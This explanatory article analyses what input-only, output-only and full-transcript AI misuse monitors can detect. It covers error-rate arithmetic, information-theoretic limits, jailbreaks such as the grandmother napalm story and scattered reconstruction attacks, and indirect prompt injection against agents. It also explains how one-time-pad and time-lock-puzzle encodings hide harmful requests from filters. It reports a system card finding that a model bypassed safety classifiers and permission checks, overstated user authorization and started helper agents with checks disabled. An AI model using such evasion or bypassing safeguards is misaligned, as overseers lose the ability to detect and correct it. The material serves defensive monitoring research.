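# What input-only, output-only and full-transcript AI monitors can and cannot catch

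## What a monitor reads: prompts, completions, conversations and accounts

An AI monitor is a program that scores the traffic between people and an AI model for signs of harm and can flag, block or escalate what it finds. Most monitors are either classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort text into harmful and harmless, or language models that follow written instructions. Companies that offer AI models to the public run monitors as a second line of defence. The models learn in training to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging a request so that the safeguards fail. Models also increasingly work as agents that run commands and edit files, and an agent can do damage its user never asked for.

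A monitor's view is the part of the traffic that the provider gives it to read. This may be a single user message or a month of a customer's conversations. No monitor can distinguish two cases whose text is identical within its view. Wider views contain more evidence, but they take more compute to process and expose more private text.

Providers have been giving their monitors more context. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presented a pair of classifiers for Claude models, one for inputs and one for outputs. Eleven months later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a design that reads inputs and outputs together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that monitors now take in more context for users whom OpenAI rates as high-risk.

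### The path of one request

A user might ask a chatbot for a program that lists every machine on an office network and the services running on each. Network administrators need such lists for routine upkeep, but intruders also want them before a break-in. In describing what the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model should block, Anthropic counts general network administration as benign, scanning publicly accessible systems as low-risk dual use, and gaining access by unauthorized means as high-risk dual use. The company says that whether work in the high-risk group is legitimate or harmful depends on context, namely who is doing it and under what authorization. Very little of that context appears in the code.

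The prompt is everything sent to the model: the user's message, any attached files, and any instructions the app's developer has added. A monitor can score the prompt before the model writes anything. Many current models then write a chain of thought, in which they work through the request before answering, and a monitor can read this too. It can also read the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that works on activations. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

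If the model is an agent, it may run the network program itself. Each such step is a tool call, and its result returns to the model as new text, so a monitor can check both the command and its result. The completion, or the model's written reply, usually streams to the user, and a monitor can score it in batches as it grows. A stored log may remain, which other monitors can review hours or weeks later.

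OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitors at most of these points. In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the activations. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check determines whether to block or resume it. All conversations also pass through a two-tier misuse monitor. The fast first tier checks only whether the text concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Text on those topics goes to a slower reasoning model, which classifies the threat the reply poses, if any, and blocks high-risk replies. The office-network request would probably reach the slower model because it is clearly about computer networks, and would probably pass.

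### Six views, from one prompt to many accounts

A monitor that reads only the prompt receives the request for a network-listing program and whatever the user chose to say about its purpose. It does not receive the model's answer, so it cannot determine whether the model refused, wrote a simple inventory script or added something more aggressive.

The completion view shows what the user received, which is the program and the model's explanation of it, but not the request. The same forty lines of code might go to an administrator or an intruder. If the user had arranged beforehand for "houses" to mean machines and "doors" to mean services, the reply would appear to describe a neighbourhood.

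An exchange is a prompt and its completion, read together. In the example, reading both shows what the houses and doors mean and lets a monitor compare the program with the job the user described. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier scores the prompt alone first, then rescores as the reply comes in, so it also includes a prompt-only check.

The whole-conversation view covers a full session, meaning one conversation or one agent run, after which the model's context is cleared. The user may have mentioned an audit ordered by the office manager ten messages before asking for the program, or may ask ten messages afterward how to get into one of the listed machines without a password. The exchange about the program is word for word the same in both conversations. For an agent, the session also contains the tool calls, including the addresses the agent actually scanned. Providers cannot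 always assemble this view. Some requests to OpenAI's API carry no lasting conversation identifier, and OpenAI says its system for catching misbehaving agents cannot join these requests into one sequence.

Account history means all the sessions tied to one user account. It might include both the network program and a conversation from the following week about weaknesses in a particular brand of server software, with no mention of a network. A person can split a harmful task this way into parts that each look harmless, which is called a decomposition attack. An account's history can also mix many people's requests, because a business that builds a product on a provider's interface may send requests from thousands of people through one account. Anthropic lets such businesses attach an identifier for each end user, which it asks them to scramble cryptographically for privacy, but attaching one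 is optional.

The widest view covers many accounts at once. Thirty accounts opened in the same week might each ask for a different piece of the same network program. They could belong to one organized group or to students working on the same assignment for a networking class. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes grouping conversations into broad topic clusters and comparing unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical use.

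These categories don't distinguish monitors by whether they read chains of thought, activations or tool calls. Two monitors may both cover a whole conversation while only one reads the model's reasoning, and for some kinds of harm the reasoning matters more than another twenty messages.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

Misuse is when a person uses a model to do harm. Misbehaviour is when a model does harm or breaks its instructions without its user asking it to. In the office network example, a user who wants the program in order to break into a competitor's machines is misusing the model. If an honest administrator asks an agent for an inventory and the agent breaks into a locked machine to complete the list, the agent is misbehaving.

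A user's intent to misuse a model may show in the prompt or in a series of requests over time. When an agent misbehaves, the prompt can be entirely innocent, and the evidence is a mismatch between the agent's instructions and its actions. A monitor needs to see both to detect the mismatch, so one that reads only prompts has almost no evidence to use. OpenAI's separate monitor for misbehaviour on Astra reads the chain of thought and the actions as well as the conversation's inputs and outputs.

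Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. It also caught the model starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. These events were detected in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a figure that excludes any the monitoring missed. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

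### Blocking a reply and reviewing a log

Monitors also differ in when they run. A blocking monitor runs during the exchange and can stop a reply before the user has all of it. It must therefore score unfinished text, and do so quickly and with little compute. Anthropic says its classifiers must process trillions of tokens.

Unfinished text is hard to train on. The training labels used by Cunningham and colleagues describe whole exchanges, but a harmful reply and a harmless one can begin with the same innocent text. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers changed the training so that their probe was not penalized for scoring such an opening as harmless, but was penalized heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one stray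 high score would not cut off the rest of a streamed reply.

Later review can use the finished text, take more time, and combine sessions that took place weeks apart. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a method that Anthropic applies to Claude's computer use. A model summarizes each interaction, and a second pass checks the summaries for problems across the account. Anthropic gives automated influence operations as an example of activity that may look like a violation only in aggregate. But by the time a reviewer finds the office-network intruder in a log, the intruder already has the program. Later review can still close the account or help improve the blocking monitors, but only if the provider has kept the text.

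OpenAI's misbehaviour monitor runs alongside the agent without delaying each step, and it can pause or end the conversation if it detects something serious. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes.

### Error rates when harm is rare

A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random innocent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

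A monitor can have a high AUC and still be useless. For example, a monitor that scores 1% of innocent conversations above every harmful one, and the other 99% below every harmful one, has an AUC of 0.99. But if the provider will accept flags on only 0.1% of innocent conversations, the threshold has to be above the scores of all the harmful ones, so recall is zero. For a monitor that runs over millions of conversations, recall at a very low false positive rate is more informative than AUC.

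Even good rates produce mostly wrong flags when harm is rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. A million conversations then include 100 harmful ones, of which the monitor flags 90 and misses 10. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 innocent ones, which is about 1,000. Out of some 1,090 flags, 90 are right, or about 8%. In general, with *b* for the share of conversations that are harmful (the base rate), *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

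share of flags that are right = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, the false positive rate matters far more than recall. Perfect recall would raise the 8% only to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to 47%.

The 0.1% in this example is close to what providers work with. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their comparisons so that each monitor flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. When they ran their final system over a month of live Claude traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, a million queries would produce 500 flags, of which at most 100 could be correct. The base rate is much harder to know, because a provider can count only the harm it finds.

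A monitor's false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per exchange, per conversation or per account. If errors fall at random, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent exchanges will flag about 3% of innocent conversations with 30 exchanges and 63% of innocent accounts with 1,000 exchanges. In practice, errors cluster among certain users. For example, a network engineer will set off a cybersecurity monitor far more often than a novelist will.

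### What follows a flag

In the example, 8% of the monitor's flags are correct, so it interrupts about eleven innocent conversations for every harmful one it catches. That error rate may be acceptable if the interruption is a single refused reply, but it is far too high for closing accounts. Providers therefore attach mild consequences to a first flag and save severe ones for stronger evidence.

A flag often leads first to a closer look by a monitor that uses more compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a probe reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Per million queries, that makes roughly 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so more than 99% of escalated queries still go through. The probe can escalate readily because its false alarms use computing time but go unnoticed by users. However, any harmful exchange the probe misses never reaches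 the better classifier.

If a flag is upheld, the provider can end the reply or take a milder step. Anthropic sometimes adds instructions to the prompt mid-conversation to steer the model away from, say, writing spam. With Fable 5, it sends blocked requests to a weaker model, which makes false positives less disruptive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on many requests that are probably benign, a "safety margin" that it made much larger for this model than in any earlier launch. It was even stricter in biology, blocking almost all queries at launch despite knowing that this would frustrate legitimate researchers.

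When an account is flagged repeatedly, OpenAI may put the account itself through deeper automated review and, in certain cases, human review. Depending on the findings, it can apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for a vetted-access programme, withdraw the riskiest capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That number is a poor measure of how much misuse the monitors catch, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaches of its terms of service and for sign-ups from unsupported countries. Users who think a ban was a mistake can appeal, and Anthropic's safeguards team can then investigate why the account was disabled.

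## When no monitor could tell harm from innocent use

A monitor can miss a harmful case because it overlooked evidence in what it was shown, or because what it was shown contained no evidence. Better training or a more capable model can fix the first problem, but only showing the monitor different information can fix the second.

In the strict sense, a monitor "cannot catch" a harm when every text it might receive is as likely to appear in a harmful case as in an innocent one. The probability distributions over its views are then identical for the two kinds of case. Any monitor of that view flags both at the same rate, so its recall equals its false positive rate, and it can catch all of the harm only by flagging every innocent case too.

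A more capable monitor doesn't help in these cases, because its decision can depend only on the text it receives, and neither does collecting more samples. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proves that if a deployed AI model that has been tampered with produces the same distribution of outputs as the clean one, no test for tampering does better than guessing, however many outputs it uses. The proof covers both simple rules and language-model judges.

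### A ceiling on recall

Usually the two distributions overlap without being identical. Statisticians measure how far apart they are with the total variation distance. Choose any set of texts, and compare the share of harmful cases that fall in the set with the share of innocent cases that do. The distance is the largest gap that any choice of set can produce. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no texts in common. For any monitor:

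recall ≤ false positive rate + total variation distance

The texts that a monitor flags form a set. Recall is the share of harmful cases that fall in that set, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that do, so the difference between them cannot exceed the largest gap over all sets. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) state this bound in *Blind to What They Can Fix* for automated checks that read only part of a program's record. Tulsiani (2025) proves the textbook form in *Information and Coding Theory*, which is that a test's false positive rate and miss rate add up to at least 1 minus the largest gap.

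Suppose the distance is 0.3 and the provider will accept a false positive rate of 0.1%. Recall is then at most 30.1%, so even the best possible monitor misses at least 69.9% of the harmful cases.

Actual recall can be far below the ceiling. Consider two ways in which requests for the office-network program might have a distance of 0.3:

- Three in ten intruders announce their plans in words that no innocent user writes, and the other seven write exactly what administrators write. A monitor can flag the three in ten without any false alarms. If it then flags 0.1% of the remaining requests at random, its recall is 30.07%, almost at the ceiling.
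- A certain phrase appears in 60% of intruders' requests and 30% of administrators' requests, which are otherwise alike. Flagging every request with the phrase gives a recall of 60%, but a false positive rate of 30%. To get down to 0.1%, the monitor can flag only one in 300 of the requests that contain the phrase, and its recall falls to 0.2%.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, explains the difference. It shows that the best monitor for a given false positive rate flags the texts with the highest likelihood ratios first and stops when it reaches that rate. A text's likelihood ratio is how many times more common it is among harmful cases than among innocent ones. An intruder's open announcement has an infinite ratio. The phrase has a ratio of 2, so recall cannot exceed twice the false positive rate.

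*Le Cam's Method* (Kandasamy, Jia and Yang, 2024) shows that flagging every text with a likelihood ratio above 1, meaning the text is more probable under harmful use than under innocent use, minimizes the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. A provider that can accept only 0.1% false positives needs a much higher cut-off. Any monitor must fail if the distributions of harmful and innocent texts are too close, but a large distance between them doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work at 0.1%.

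*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies the same inequality to software that tries to recognize AI-written text. As models write more like people, the distance shrinks and the limit on every detector tightens. Intruders who copy the phrasing of ordinary administrators would likewise shrink the distance for a misuse monitor. Longer records can increase the distance, but the proof in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* shows that *N* independent samples have at most *N* times the distance of one. If each exchange has a distance of 0.001, then 30 independent exchanges have a distance of at most 0.03.

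### Evidence that a monitor overlooks

Nobody can calculate this distance directly, because the full distributions of real traffic are unknown, but any working monitor gives a lower limit. For example, a recall of 60% at a false positive rate of 1% shows that the distance is at least 0.59. A monitor that fails shows very little, because another monitor that sees the same text might succeed. Establishing that evidence is absent therefore requires an argument about how the text came to be written, since experiments can only establish that evidence is present.

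An experiment by Cao and colleagues shows that a monitor can miss most of the failures it is meant to catch. AI agents wrote programs for five kinds of task, including arcade games and office software, along with checks to detect when a program stopped working. The researchers then changed the environment so that many of the programs failed. In four of the five kinds of task, the checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed between 52% and 89% of the failures.

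The records already contained most of the evidence of the failures. In the three of those domains where a program's successes could be counted, a simple rule raised an alarm whenever the count fell below half its usual level. It missed only 7% to 9% of the failures and rarely raised false alarms. In one arcade game, the researchers kept the programs fixed and added randomly chosen statistics from the records to the checks. Misses fell from 51% with one added statistic to about 4% with 32.

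Instructions also affected how much the checks missed. When the researchers told Codex that its checks were the only thing that would call it back to make repairs, the miss rate of newly written checks fell from 69% to 6% in the arcade game and from 95% to 0% in the office software. Three open models still missed 84% to 100% after being told the same thing. So a failure that seems undetectable with one model's checks can be caught by another's. These checks looked for broken programs, but the distinction between missing and overlooked evidence also applies to misuse.

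Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, split such oversights into two parts for monitors that read a model's reasoning. The "information gap" is the monitor's error in predicting from that reasoning what the model will do. The "elicitation error" is its error in judging an output even when it knows what the output is. The researchers expect elicitation error to be the larger part with current models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. For example, a monitor may read the incriminating passage and still accept the model's misleading excuse. More computation or a more capable monitor can reduce elicitation error.

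### Which views contain which

An exchange includes both the prompt and the completion, and each wider view includes all the narrower ones. Neither the prompt nor the completion includes the other, and either can be the more informative.

In the office-network example, an administrator and an intruder may receive the same program, so that only their prompts differ. If the model answers two identical requests differently, one with a plain inventory script and the other with something more aggressive, only the completions differ. A provider that can read only one half of the exchange must decide which case worries it more.

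When one view does contain another, the larger view is at least as good for an ideal monitor, meaning one that knows both distributions and has unlimited computing power. Such a monitor can always ignore what it doesn't need. The general principle is the data processing inequality. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) states that computing on data cannot increase the information the data carries about anything else. Cutting a conversation down to one exchange and summarizing it are both computations on the conversation. The total variation distance obeys the same rule, so it can only stay the same or fall when a provider discards text.

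Anwar and colleagues prove a version of this for chains of thought. They compare an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt with one that also reads the reasoning. Reading the reasoning never lowers accuracy and raises it by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the information about the harm that the reasoning adds to the prompt. If the reasoning only repeats the prompt, *I* is zero and accuracy does not improve.

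The inequality need not hold for real monitors, which have limited computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting messages, which adds no information in the classical sense because an observer with unlimited computing power could have worked out the contents anyway. But a real reader may be able to understand the messages only after they are decrypted. A summary of a long session can likewise help a real monitor, even though it contains less information than the session.

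Giving a monitor more to read can also make detection worse. In the framework of Xu and colleagues, extra input never makes prediction worse, provided the observer can ignore that input entirely, a condition they call "optional ignorance". A language model given a hundred pages of log cannot reliably ignore ninety-nine of them, and in some experiments longer inputs have lowered detection.

### A key in the prompt and a message in the completion

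Reading the prompt and the completion together is different from running a separate monitor on each. The one-time pad, a method from cryptography, shows the difference most clearly.

Suppose the model's answer is a single digit, 7 if it is harmful and 2 if it is harmless. The prompt contains a key, a digit the user picked at random. The model adds the key to its answer and drops any tens, so with a key of 5, the harmful 7 becomes 12 and then 2. With a key of 0, the harmless 2 also comes out as 2. Whichever answer the model gives, the key and the completion are each equally likely to be any of the ten digits. The distance between the harmful and harmless cases is therefore 0 for the prompt and 0 for the completion. It is 1 for the full exchange, because anyone who has both digits can recover the answer by subtracting the key from the completion and adding ten if the result is negative. A longer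 message works the same way, with a fresh random digit for each digit of the message.

Two separate monitors can do almost nothing here, even if the provider acts whenever either one flags an exchange. Each monitor flags harmful and innocent exchanges at the same rate. The pair's recall is at most the sum of the two rates, and its false positive rate is at least the larger of them, so recall is at most twice the false positive rate. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the pair catches at most 0.2% of harmful exchanges. A single monitor that reads both halves and does the subtraction catches all of them with no false positives.

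The example assumes that innocent users also send random-looking text. Some do, such as developers who paste in test data, passwords and compressed files. But if nearly all strings of random digits came from people with something to hide, the string itself would be evidence that a prompt monitor could flag. A joint monitor can also fail in practice because it does not do the subtraction, even though the evidence is there.

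The two halves could be in different sessions or accounts, rather than in a prompt and its completion, with each looking innocent alone. This is consistent with the rule that *N* samples have at most *N* times the distance of one, because that rule assumes independent samples and here the second half depends on the first.

### The toxicologist and the poisoner

A toxicologist and a poisoner ask a chatbot, in the same words, what dose of a common heart medicine is fatal and how soon symptoms appear. The model cannot treat them differently, so its replies to both come from the same distribution. For these requests, the distance between harmful and innocent use is 0 for the prompt, the completion and the full exchange.

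A monitor can easily recognize the topic of this question, but if 1 in every 1,000 people who ask it is a poisoner, the monitor cannot tell which one. It can flag everyone, no one, or a random share, and in each case the poisoner is as likely to be flagged as a medical student. Reading the reply would confirm that the model had given out the dose, but it would reveal nothing more about the user's purpose, because the reply depends only on the prompt.

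Seeing the rest of the conversation or the account's history may help a monitor tell a poisoner from a toxicologist. The poisoner might go on to ask what an autopsy would find, and the toxicologist's account might contain a year of questions about treating overdoses. But a careful poisoner can stop after a single question, and then even the full text may never show which of them asked it.

Some research on intent avoids this problem by design. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, and the wording of the request changes with the intent. A good score shows that a model responds to intent when the user reveals it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) is closer to the toxicologist's case because it pairs the same ambiguous question, word for word, with one benign and one malicious scenario. One of its questions asks which documents can verify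 a person's identity, and in the benign scenario the person asking is a notary preparing for a signing. Nothing in the question reveals which scenario is true. *OpenSafeIntent* recommends limited help when intent is ambiguous, which can reduce the harm without identifying the poisoner, but also gives the toxicologist a poorer answer.

The monitor lacks a fact about the person. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that safety systems currently infer such context from what users type, which an adversary can make up. If the toxicologist and the poisoner both write "I am a toxicologist", the distance is still 0. Wybitul proposes that providers verify users through ID checks, institutional affiliations or professional certificates, with stricter checks for riskier topics. This would give the monitor information that a user cannot simply type.

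If 90% of the legitimate askers could show a suitable credential and only 5% of the poisoners could, the distance would rise from 0 to 0.85. Refusing everyone without a credential would stop 95% of the poisoners, along with 10% of the legitimate askers. A provider might accept that false positive rate if the only consequence is a message asking the user to verify. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every pathogen-related question would affect only 0.85% of all queries.

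OpenAI's vetted-access programmes work this way. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the applicant's institution. Its cybersecurity programme includes a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. These checks establish who someone is and where they work, which is good evidence of their purpose but not proof, since a hospital toxicologist planning a murder would pass them.

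## Monitors that read only the prompt

A prompt monitor scores the user's input before the model starts its reply. If the monitor blocks the request, the model generates no reply, so there is no harmful text for anyone to copy and the provider saves the cost of generation. The monitor also never has to score unfinished text.

Many prompt monitors are small classifiers. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters. Its input is a list of labels followed by the text to be judged. The labels include "safe" and "unsafe", 14 kinds of harm and 11 known jailbreak strategies. The model scores every label in a single pass, so it can process up to 16 times as much text per second as larger guard models, which write their verdicts token by token. On five public sets of test prompts, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here on a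 scale of 0 to 100) averaged 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best larger guard, which has 7 billion parameters. These test sets contain a much higher share of harmful prompts than ordinary traffic does, so precision, the share of flags that are right, would be much lower in live use.

A provider can also update a filter without retraining the model behind it. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) gives this as one reason companies can patch new jailbreaks quickly.

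Probes cost even less to run than small classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it reads a prompt. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a probe for most prompts and Gemini for the 8% with the least certain probe scores gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google DeepMind used these findings when it added misuse probes to the public versions of Gemini.

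### What the prompt does not contain

Some harm first appears in the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about how toxic a pesticide is. Several paragraphs in, the model's reply might turn into instructions for making a poison. A harmful prompt can also get a safe reply, as when a model answers a request for arson techniques with a refusal or an account of how investigators study fires. In the data Lenin and colleagues collected to train their monitor, at least 45% of the replies to harmful prompts were safe. That share reflects their mix of models, some with weakened safety training, and would be different for a commercial chatbot.

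Lenin and colleagues also built pairs of examples with the same prompt, one with a safe answer and one with an unsafe answer. A monitor that reads only the prompt gives both examples the same score, so it always gets one of them wrong. An early version of their monitor received the answers too but had learned to rely on the prompt, and it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

The prompt also lacks evidence when a user makes a false claim that an honest user might make too, as when a poisoner claims to be a toxicologist. Other false stories leave the harmful request visible in the prompt. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, describes a jailbreak in which the user asks for a bedtime story like the ones a late grandmother told about her work in a napalm factory. The monitor cannot check whether the grandmother existed,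 but it doesn't need to. The request for napalm instructions is in the text, so a monitor that lets this prompt through has missed evidence that was available to it.

Kramár and colleagues measured how much such stories help an attacker. They had one model rewrite cyberattack requests as narratives and another verify that the replies were still harmful. The probe they selected for further tests missed 42% of the narratives, compared with 9% of plainly worded attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a monitor, also missed 9% of the plain attacks but only 21% of the narratives. The probe also flagged 7% of legitimate security questions that resembled attacks, and Gemini flagged 14%.

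For an agent, the user's request may be only a small part of what the model reads. After the request passes the check, the agent goes on to open emails, web pages and files, and a third party may have planted instructions in any of them, which is called indirect prompt injection. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, tested four agents based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on AgentDojo, a public set of such attacks. The agents carried out the planted instructions in 2,480 of 10,439 attacked runs, or about 24%. A monitor that read only the users' requests would have had no evidence of these attacks, because the planted instructions all arrived later. The provider can run the monitor again on each new document, but then it is monitoring the session, not just the user's prompt.

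### Describing the agent to the monitor

Whether a request is acceptable can depend on which agent receives it. Examining a malicious prompt is normal work for a security agent but not for one that books holidays. Copty and colleagues wrote 887 test interactions for 35 fictional agents and sorted them into four classes. Benign requests fit the agent's job, and out-of-scope requests are made in good faith but fall outside it. Abusive requests deliberately try to use the agent for something else, and malicious ones attempt an attack.

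The researchers then had one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, classify the interactions under three conditions, which differed only in what the model was told about the agent. In all three, including the one they called "input-only", the model received the user's request, the conversation history and any tool responses. The "intent profile" is a structured summary of the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data limits and prohibited behaviour, extracted from the same documents that the raw-context detector received in full. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four classes.

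| Detector | Information about the agent | Macro-F1 | F1, malicious | F1, out-of-scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-only | None | 43% | 41% | 2% |
| Raw context | Company policies, role rules and agent configuration | 45% | 50% | 8% |
| Profile-based | Intent profile extracted from those documents | 79% | 72% | 76% |

The input-only detector could hardly identify out-of-scope requests because its input did not include the agent's scope. Adding the documents raised macro-F1 by only two points, but replacing them with the profile, which summarizes them, raised it by another 34. Since summarizing adds no information, most of the improvement came from evidence that the raw-context detector had been given but failed to use.

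The size of the gain may not carry over to real companies. Language models wrote the policies and the interactions, and the benchmark defines its four classes in terms of an intent profile, which may favour the detector that receives one. The gains were smaller on AgentDojo, where the success of an attack could be checked in the simulated environment. Monitors that read the complete run had an AUC of 0.84 with no description of the agent, 0.90 with its raw configuration and 0.95 with the profile.

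Copty and colleagues also used the profile to rewrite or block suspect text before it reached the agent. In simulations, this raised the average share of cases handled correctly from 69% to 85%, but lowered the share of benign requests the agent fulfilled from 97% to 91%.

### Harmful requests in long prompts

A monitor can miss a harmful request simply because the prompt is long. Kramár and colleagues placed cyberattack requests before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code, in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They had trained most of their probes only on short prompts. A simple probe that averages its scores over all the tokens missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts, but only 14% of those in short ones. A 50-token request in a million-token prompt makes up only 1/20,000 of the tokens being averaged.

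An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%. The probe the researchers selected missed only 3%. It computes a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

Keeping the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because the probe has more chances to raise one. One variant caught every long attack but flagged 82% of innocent long prompts. The selected probe flagged 1.2%, still twelve times the 0.1% rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed on ordinary chatbot conversations.

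Monitors that read text can fail in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, but the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55%. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1%, though it cost 22 times as much to train.

### Reconstruction attacks

In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a single prompt that otherwise looks innocent, such as a large body of code, and has the model reassemble them. All the evidence is in the prompt, but a monitor has to assemble the pieces to recognize the harmful request.

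Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks of this kind got past the input classifier in Anthropic's earlier system. The attacks often became detectable once the model began to answer, because it reassembled the pieces in ways that resembled ciphers the classifiers had learned to block. This was one reason Anthropic moved to a classifier that reads the exchange, which proved harder for red-teamers to defeat.

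The disguise makes the model less capable. The researchers used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to test two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised replies. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of the questions correctly without the attacks, 32% under one and 49% under the other. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that impair the model less.

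### When the filter is weaker than the model

Better training may close such gaps one at a time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no amount of training would be enough, provided the monitor has much less computing time than the model. They call monitors "filters". Their argument has four premises:

- The model gives harmful answers to at least some prompts.
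- Innocent users send many different prompts, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. Its makers can test it against the model, but it has no access to the model's internal workings.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that one person can create quickly but that take anyone else a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

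The premise about speed fits current practice, since a filter as large as the model could double the cost of every request. Marinov and Fitzgerald add that if a filter were as capable as the model, the provider could use the filter in the model's place. Such a filter would also need to be made safe.

The standard time-lock puzzle uses repeated squaring. In a small example, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The person who set the puzzle can take a shortcut because they know that 77 is 7 × 11. They multiply 6 by 10 (one less than each factor) to get 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. Anyone can factor 77, but when the primes are hundreds of digits long, cryptographers believe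 that an outsider has to do every squaring in turn.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. After suitable processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random coin flips, and the attacker hides them in ordinary wording. For example, a letter-writer could flip a coin to choose between "hello" and "hi", then another to choose between "big" and "large", and so on. A reader who knows the system can work out the flips from the letter. If the attacker replaces the flips with the disguised puzzle, the letter looks like any other.

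The model in the proof recovers the flips, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish these prompts from harmless ones. The prompts do contain the evidence, and a filter with unlimited time could find every hidden request, but training can't make up for a lack of time.

Ball and colleagues also consider a model that shares a secret key with the attacker. Then, under a weaker cryptographic assumption, the attacker can get past even a filter that runs for longer than the model. If the attacker and model use the key only once, as in the one-time pad, the prompt contains no evidence for the filter to find.

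The theorem does not rule out filters that are only somewhat weaker than the model, such as one with a tenth of the model's running time. If the model can perform *t* steps in sequence, the theorem applies to filters limited to roughly *t*^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were ½, for example, a model that takes a million steps would defeat filters that take about a thousand. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability, which is more than the theorem proves.

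### When the filter cannot compute the harm

Theorem 4 in the 2025 version concerns a filter that reads both the prompt and the answer and is allowed to run for longer than the model. The filter still cannot work out whether the answer is harmful, because that depends on what happens when someone acts on it. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

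In the proof, the model hides a time-lock puzzle in an ordinary-looking answer, and the puzzle takes too long for any efficient filter to solve. The researchers then define harm so that it depends on the solution. No efficient filter can therefore tell the harmful answers from the harmless ones, even with the full exchange.

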